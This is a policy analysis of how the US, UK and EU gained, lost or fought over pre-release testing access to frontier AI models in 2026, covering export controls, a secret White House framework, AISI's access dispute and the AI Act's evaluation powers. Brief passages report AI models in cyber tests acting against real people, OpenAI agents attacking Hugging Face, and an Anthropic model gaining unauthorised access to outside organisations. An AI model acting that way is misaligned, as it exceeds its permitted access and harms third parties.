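The directive could apply to a German engineer in San Francisco because US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled technical plans to a French employee at its California office, the law treats the disclosure as an export to France, even though nothing has crossed a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule applies to any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and the destination is that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign.

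It is much less clear that a person who types a question into Fable receives any technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts it, since the user sees only an answer and never the weights, the design or the source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce had also treated the remote use of cloud software as not an export in three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which, as Mayer Brown points out, suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

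Commerce could answer that the risk of distillation makes mere access equivalent to a release. The essay replies that a skilled engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. This is a good legal argument, but the facts favour Commerce somewhat more, since Anthropic itself has complained of large-scale distillation.

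The letter was also unusual in its scope and legal grounds. Commerce often uses private "is informed" letters to tell companies that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* gives the typical case of a sale of chip-making equipment to a named Chinese buyer. This letter covered every foreign national. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, which does little to explain a licence requirement for Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

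By contrast, giving model weights to a foreigner probably is a release of technology, according to the essay. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have put the weights of advanced models on the export-control list and set country-by-country caps on chips. In May 2025, the Commerce Department under Trump announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation". In June 2026, the department imposed a licence requirement that was broader in one respect, because it covered using a model as well as possessing its weights.

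The legal position of foreign testers depends on how much access they have to a model. If a British or Japanese institute received weights for white-box testing, Commerce could argue fairly conventionally that the developer had exported something. It would have to rely on the disputed theory behind the June letter if the institute only sent questions to a server in the United States. Unreleased models are also more exposed because export rules exempt software that has already circulated widely. Anthropic might have claimed that exemption for Fable, but a model that nobody outside the company has used could not qualify.

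No court had endorsed the theory when Commerce withdrew the letter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued a week earlier, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether he had held other models to the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

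### Choosing the customers

Before June, the government had already begun to influence who could use the most powerful models. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The annex to the 26 June letter went further because it amounted to an official list of customers.

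On the same day, another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, announced that it was releasing new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It had told the government who the partners were. The developer called the arrangement a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

The arrangement soon looked less temporary. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI through a programme called Gold Eagle (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Until then the developers had chosen the companies themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Now a developer would need government approval before bringing partners into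 a launch, according to Quartz's (2026) summary of the CNBC report. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

These reports rely on anonymous sources and concern restricted release rather than testing. But who receives a model early also matters to foreign governments. A government that cannot test a model may still hope that its banks and power companies will get early access, and the US government would now have a say in that too. If CNBC's sources are right, the order's joint selection of partners had become something closer to a US government veto within seven weeks.

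### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The framework that the June order called for was due on 1 August. Two days later the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials had sent a draft to selected companies, which returned it with suggested changes. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed the final version at the White House on 4 August. The White House did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Smaller companies and developers of open models, which anyone can download,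 mostly did not get to see it.

The public knows of the contents through people who were briefed on those meetings and spoke to reporters. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they said that only some government employees would be able to use a model under review, in a high-security environment with detailed logs of everyone who opened the model. Officials from several agencies would take part. The White House also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the public version but leaves less time to fix the problems testers find.

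These precautions are sensible and resemble what security specialists recommend for private testers. It is unclear from Axios' account whether "stored" means that the government would hold a copy of the model on its own machines or that the model would stay on the developer's servers. If the government holds a copy, the weights would leave the developer's control for up to 30 days, which could matter a great deal to developers.

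The definition of a covered model also seems to have shifted. The order describes a classified threshold for cyber abilities. Axios' sources said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. One source summed up the government's message as "you know when you're making a new frontier model". That might be enough for a developer, but it doesn't let a foreign ministry predict which models Washington will review first.

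The framework's defenders argued for keeping it secret because of national security and because the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good grounds to classify the benchmark, but there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is persuasive, because an attacker might learn from the test questions which weaknesses worry the NSA but would gain nothing useful from knowing that the review lasts 30 days.

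More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the text. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Secrecy may also weaken the review, because companies may decide not to join a process they know little about. Semafor heard this worry from the industry. A voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies had signed by 30 September covers the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

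### The case for American control, and the objections

The government's argument starts from the fact that a model that can find unknown software flaws is equally useful to people who fix them and people who exploit them, so whoever gets it first has a head start. The June order therefore tells agencies to prioritise defending military, intelligence and civilian government networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. Allies would benefit from some of this work without seeing the model. If American testers find a flaw in a widely used operating system, the fix protects a hospital in Lyon as well as one in Ohio, but it doesn't protect software that only the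 French hospital uses.

This argument supports delaying wide release by some weeks. It is a weaker reason to deny an allied testing institute access during those weeks, because the institute could find dangers that the Americans had missed. The risk of a leak is a reason to hesitate, but how strong a reason depends on who is testing the model and how much access they have.

The second part of the case is about adversaries. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, and the June letter cited a rule on foreign military intelligence. Export control is an established and fast way to deny technology to a rival. But the June directive made no distinction between a Chinese intelligence officer and a Canadian paralegal. Officials could have made that distinction case by case through licences, but there was no time to apply for one.

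Critics objected to the speed. In a single evening, with no warning and no stated reason, allies lost tools for defending their networks, and Axios reported that their cyber capabilities suffered. Neither the June order nor the letters set out a way to appeal. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It had obtained none of those things when it got its models back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) therefore treats the withdrawal of the controls as the end of one crisis and not a settlement of the policy.

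A foreign government is in an even weaker position than Anthropic was, since it has no seat at the meetings and no published criteria to meet. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that outsiders did not know whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. The following month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make British testers wait until American ones had finished.

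## The United Kingdom: access given, withheld and restored

AISI had been examining unreleased American models for more than two years when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make British testers wait. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, so the institute had to persuade foreign companies one at a time to give it access, and at first they withheld it.

### How the institute got in

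In spring 2024, a few months after developers had agreed at Bletchley to testing, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting AISI test them. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without a British test. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He added that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", although Anthropic was working with AISI on a way to do it.

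Clegg objected to the number of governments that might ask for access, and Clark to the practical difficulty of testing before launch, rather than to the risk of leaks. Clegg's concern applies to the second government to ask as well as the twentieth. Testing before launch is difficult because developers often change a model until shortly before release, so they have to settle on a version early enough for outsiders to test it and for the developer to act on the findings.

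By June 2024 Anthropic had found a way to share models before release, and that month it gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI shared its results with the American institute. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version together before its October release. Their joint report in November covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. In December they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. Joint testing partly addressed Clegg's complaint, because a company already working with the American institute could work with the British one in the same exercise.

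By 2026 AISI was routinely testing the leading models. It had access to Anthropic's Mythos when the model first launched in April, according to Kelly. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A published evaluation does not prove that AISI had a model before customers did. The evidence of early access is stronger for Fable 5, released in June, because Anthropic named AISI among the testers who had attacked the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

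### Which British assets counted

Britain spends £80 million a year on the institute, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The money pays for work that developers find useful, though no developer has said that it gave the institute access because of its funding.

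AISI's staff spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to design, build and secure Zero Energy, the simulated company network on which AISI tested the two Astra models, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the level at which it promises its strongest protections, and AISI's results supported that rating. A tester with these skills gives a developer an independent check that it did not have to build itself, which is much more than a ministry could offer if it could only ask for a demonstration.

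The joint tests of 2024 and ministers' explanation of the return of access in 2026 also show AISI's closeness to American agencies. AISI has strong links in Britain too. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed Zero Energy's design.

British officials believe that AISI's lack of regulatory power also helps it get access. They fear that the institute could lose its early access if a new regulator were created, according to a Guardian report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*. RUSI similarly reports that developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it regulates them. But AISI had no regulatory power in early 2024 either, when companies were turning it away, so lacking that power was not enough to secure access.

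Vetted staff and secure premises are the hardest assets to assess. A developer would probably want both, and AISI's ties to the security services should make them easier to provide. Yet neither ministers nor developers publicly credited either one when AISI's access was in dispute. Developers' own defences may be weaker than the argument about testers implies. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, an outside tester with no copy of the weights adds little to the risk of theft.

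### September: one model withheld, another shared

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times first reported this about a week later. British officials saw the decision as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to Kelly.

Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to add others, including foreign partners. This restriction on release explained why a British bank could not use Mythos 5.1, but the announcement did not mention testing by governments. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, conflates release with government testing by writing that Anthropic had supplied the model only to "US vetting organisations". The programmes he then describes are for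 security professionals and life scientists who want to use the model in their work.

On 3 September, two days after the Mythos launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. The Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI had tested the model before release. Another American developer withheld access from the institute that same week.

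AISI's accident in July could be the reason for the difference, though Anthropic has not said so. The institute reported on 4 August that models in its tests had acted against real people, and that the worst behaviour came from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such behaviour in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. A company might well hesitate to hand over its next version four weeks after AISI's report. But OpenAI shared its most capable model with AISI after the incident was public. Anthropic also published its assessment in October alongside an AISI report on the same events, which suggests that Anthropic and AISI were still working together.

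On 24 September, Politico gave a better explanation, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico understood that Anthropic had so far complied.

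The United States gave two official reasons. First, it wanted to check that its own systems were secure before partners received the models, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. This is a security argument, though it doesn't accuse AISI of being careless. The second reason was a claim of ownership. A senior official told Politico that the Americans should go first "because they're American companies".

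It is unclear when the request was made. Butcher writes that it prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but he also dates the request to September, and Anthropic launched that model on 1 September. The timing would make sense if Anthropic already knew of the policy, which the official said applied to "every new frontier model". But an earlier policy would make it harder to explain how AISI came to test GPT-6 Astra before 3 September. American testers may have finished with that model by then, or the policy may have been newer and less consistent than the official suggested.

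The request also came too late for some of the models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had left AISI out. Once the models were on sale, AISI could query them like any other customer, but it had lost the chance to test them before release.

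Britain responded mildly in public. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model, and the Cabinet Office had earlier stressed that AISI was still collaborating with the company. Neither threatened consequences. Britain had no contract or law to invoke, and it needed both companies' goodwill to get access to the next model.

### What waiting in line costs

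The US government can test a model first without shutting out the UK. The June executive order allows it up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners receive it. If American testers finish a week early, AISI can do a good deal of testing before release. If they take the full 30 days and the developer releases the model the next day, AISI gets no time to test it beforehand, even though nobody has refused it access.

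A day's notice would be almost useless to AISI for some of its tests. In its Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into the network. Testers can run several attempts at once, but a single attempt may still last nearly two days, and staff then have to work out what happened and tell the developer.

### Why Washington changed course

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its objection. The British government confirmed the next day that AISI would continue testing models before release. According to Butcher, The Telegraph listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose models AISI would be able to test, although the September request had concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

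Almost everything known about why access was restored comes from the British side. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and he also credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Ministers have an interest in presenting the reversal as a diplomatic success. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

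Attitudes in Washington may have been changing anyway. Two days before The Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, interpreted the decision to restore British access as part of a softer line on international safety work. But the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Nothing in the reports suggests that AISI had to improve its security to regain access.

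The two governments have not published any terms, so it is uncertain whether American testers still go first, how long they may take or whether the White House could make the same request again. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

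### What AISI has tested since

The clearest evidence of restored access is Constantin's account that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, which left it four days to act on anything the institute found.

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote.

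A real attacker would face a harder job, because AISI had switched off the safeguards and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. The results were still alarming enough that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. The public learned of the results two weeks after the model went on sale, but the government had known since mid-November.

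AISI had GPT-6 Astra before its September release, but the published accounts give no dates for the model's Zero Energy runs, which may have taken place after the release.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes | Anthropic's statement in June |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations only | No | Kelly; Jones |
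| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office; OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Kelly |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November, to approved organisations | Probably | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes, on 10–13 November | Constantin |

### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

The September dispute came during a British debate about whether to regulate frontier AI at all. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Another Labour MP, Alex Sobel, had already proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

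In October the government moved towards compulsion by proposing a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece written two days before Parliament was due to debate the clause, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refused. The power would work through critical infrastructure, so if an energy company used a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier.

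On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and wanted such access to cover models that anyone can download as well. She also contrasted AISI's £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year.

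Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty the next day. He told the BBC that Britain would have a problem if it took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He thought no country could pass such a law on its own, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

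Reynolds's warning could mean two things. Officials quoted in The Guardian fear that AISI would lose the ability to test models before release. Business Quarter takes him to mean that British businesses would lose the use of the models, because developers might hold products back from a market with extra requirements. The second loss would also hurt the government, which had used frontier AI in two pilots to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in its own systems. But a law could cause either loss without the other. A developer might sell to Britain while giving AISI only the minimum the law required, or it might keep cooperating with AISI while delaying its British launch.

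Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. Yet Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and even if the Act explained the whole gap between Britain and the EU, it would account for only four in every hundred releases. However, the figures count every release equally, and Reynolds is worried about losing the few models that matter most.

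Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. He argues that developers want British customers, and that a country does not have to host a company to regulate what it sells there. The autumn's events help his side in one way, since Britain lost access to a model even though it had not passed any law.

Byrne's approach would not have solved that problem, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain and a duty attached to British sales would not have applied to it. The duty could have covered Opus 5.5 and the two smaller GPT-6 models, which were on general sale. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have had to choose between a British law and a White House request. They might have used the law to press Washington for permission, or launched later in Britain. A company that depends on the US government for export permission and contracts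 would probably not defy it for the sake of the British market.

As an alternative, the British government hopes to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to secure an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. It is keeping the option of acting at home first. Unlike a British statute, such an agreement could bind the US government, which asked the developers to wait, if the United States signed and kept to it. That is unlikely to happen soon, because the Trump administration prefers to let American developers largely police themselves.

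### What a second Britain could expect

A government that copied AISI would need tens of millions of pounds a year, engineers who could otherwise work for the developers, and several years to build a reputation. These would make it a more useful tester but wouldn't prevent a loss of access like the one in September. Britain had all of them, along with one of the closest intelligence alliances in the world, and still had to wait. It recovered its access in weeks, apparently because a minister could lobby the White House. If a country that matters less to Washington lost access, officials there might not be willing to reconsider.

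Such a government would benefit from preparing to be left out. An institute with its tests ready can start on the day a model goes on sale, as AISI could with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and advise hospitals and power companies within days. It would be testing the model with its safeguards on, and attackers would have the model too, but the delay would be short. Even testing after release was impossible with Mythos 5.1, because no British organisation could buy it.

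## The European Union: a legal power to test, held by a regulator

Britain had no law to invoke when Anthropic left AISI out in September 2026. By contrast, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power since 2 August to make developers give its testers access to their models and to fine those that refuse. But the office also regulates the companies whose models it wants to test, and the law may not cover a model until its developer puts it on the European market.

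### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act entitles the Commission to documents and information about a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm), especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. In either case, it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* requires a request for access to state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

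Article 92 mentions only remote connections, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, the machines that host the model, the ability to change the model's state while it runs, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. This is white-box access, but the Commission can ask only for what suits the purpose of the evaluation.

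The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider their security arrangements and their independence, including any contracts with developers in the previous 12 months. The independence requirement could count against evaluators who know unreleased models well, because they have usually gained that knowledge by working with the developers, as SecureBio did with OpenAI. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

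The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model or order the developer to withdraw it.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027. The amendments did not change these powers. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

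### Can the office test an unreleased model?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The European Commission's *GPAI guidelines consultation* (2025) quotes the definition in full. Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models, so a developer can argue that it does not apply to a model still in the laboratory.

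Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over whether the Act covers testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission began investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers replied that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

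The Commission takes a broader view. Its guidelines, which do not bind a court, treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission while they are still developing it (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in July that advanced models must be evaluated before they enter the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

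Virkkunen's statement can be true even if her officials have no right to do the testing. A developer could meet a duty to evaluate its model by running its own tests and hiring an outside firm. The implementing regulation supports the Commission better, because it allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. But the Commission would first need to make a preliminary finding that the developer had broken the Act, which is hard to do for a model it has not examined. The regulation also cannot widen the Act it implements.

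Once a model is on sale, the office can probably ask what the developer did during development, but it cannot count on the several weeks of access before launch that AISI hopes to get. If a developer never offers a model in Europe, as with Mythos 5.1 in September, the office has no European sale on which to base a demand.

### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises its terms. A developer that signs must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk, unless it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return they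 receive adequate access, which may include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning, the probabilities behind its answers and the version with the fewest safeguards.

These are examples, not a minimum. RUSI complains that evaluators and developers still don't agree on what "appropriate access" means. One developer could offer an evaluator two weeks of questions and answers, another could give access to the model's internals, and both could call the access appropriate. The developer also chooses the evaluator, so an evaluator that insists on more access may lose the work.

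The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises criteria for evaluators under the Code. These would help determine who is qualified, but would not guarantee a qualified evaluator more than a login. The plan also acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and aims to create a European evaluation capacity by 2027.

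The Code requires developers to send the AI Office any available reports by outside evaluators along with their own report on the model. The Office therefore learns what the evaluators found, but it cannot rerun a test or try a question that they left out. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it is not bound by it.

### How Europe got Mythos

In 2026, European officials tried much harder to get restricted models for defensive use than to test them. Apart from AISI, the first recipients of Mythos in April were mainly American, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

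On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that her talks with Anthropic had not yet produced access. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had declined to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, responded with a threat that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure that it received Mythos "if needed".

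By 11 May, OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software flaws (Sharecast News, 2026). George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted European institutions, utilities and infrastructure to be "properly defended". OpenAI was also presenting itself as the helpful alternative to Anthropic. Osborne added that OpenAI had begun contacting member states, though it is unclear how many received the model. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients on the EU side, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

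Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

The offer still lacked terms. A source told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was a framework for secure access. Heise reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. The Europeans, too, worried about confidentiality, because an agency that uses an outside company's model to look for weaknesses in its networks may reveal them to that company.

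The American export controls of June then cut off foreign users. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access after intense lobbying. Yet the Commission did not announce that ENISA had Mythos 5 until 10 September, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). Bertuzzi may have meant an earlier version, or the offer of access. By 10 September Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations, so ENISA's new model was no longer the latest.

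ENISA also received two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. The Commission announced ENISA's access to Astra a week after the model's public release, so the announcement does not show that ENISA had access before release. Newman does not list the AI Office, which has the power to test models, among the recipients.

### Do developers avoid the AI Office because it is a regulator?

Bertuzzi writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred evaluations by AISI because it has no regulatory power, and RUSI makes a similar claim. Neither quotes a company giving that reason. In reports of the 2026 talks, Anthropic's side cited short notice, and the later discussions were about secure access.

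The motive is plausible, though. One of the two purposes of an Article 92 evaluation is to check whether the developer has complied with the law, and the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. A developer that shows AISI a dangerous flaw gets advice on fixing it, but showing the same flaw to the AI Office may also give the regulator evidence against the developer.

Information can also leave the AI Office. Under the original *Article 75*, the office has 30 days to supply relevant information to a national authority that is investigating a high-risk AI system and cannot get what it needs about the underlying model. The last paragraph of *Article 78* allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have promised to protect it adequately. If the Commission opens a case against one developer, that developer's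 outside lawyers and technical experts may read unredacted documents from other companies. Under the implementing regulation, a company that volunteers documents for such a case agrees to this access in advance, which gives it a reason to volunteer fewer documents.

The Act also contains substantial protections for confidential information. *Article 78*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, obliges everyone involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets and source code. Outside experts have the same duty and must maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss them if they fail to. Lawyers who read a rival's documents may not pass them to their client, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the lawyers. Article 75 covers information relevant to a particular investigation, which would rarely include a model's weights. On paper,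 these rules are much firmer than the American executive order, which leaves confidentiality to an unpublished framework.

One rule does weaken security. The Commission may require a developer to disable logging of testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This stops the developer from learning what the regulator is looking for. But without logs, the developer could not follow Hurel and colleagues' recommendation to check testers' questions for signs of distillation, and might not notice that someone had stolen a tester's login. A developer could reasonably object to this rule even if the AI Office could not issue fines.

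The events of 2026 only partly support the explanation that developers are less willing to share models with regulators. Anthropic gave Mythos to AISI in April and later to ENISA, neither of which enforces the AI Act against developers. But OpenAI offered its cyber model to the Commission, with the AI Office among the possible recipients. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the offer was for defensive use and came before the enforcement powers began. AISI's loss of access in September is stronger evidence against it, because AISI has no regulatory power.

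The AI Office also has less to offer as a tester than AISI. In June it had more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, which campaigns for AI safety, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. AISI had been testing unreleased models for nearly two years by the time Mythos appeared. The office's regulatory role probably makes developers more cautious, but they would have had other reasons to go to AISI first.

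### Leverage before and after release

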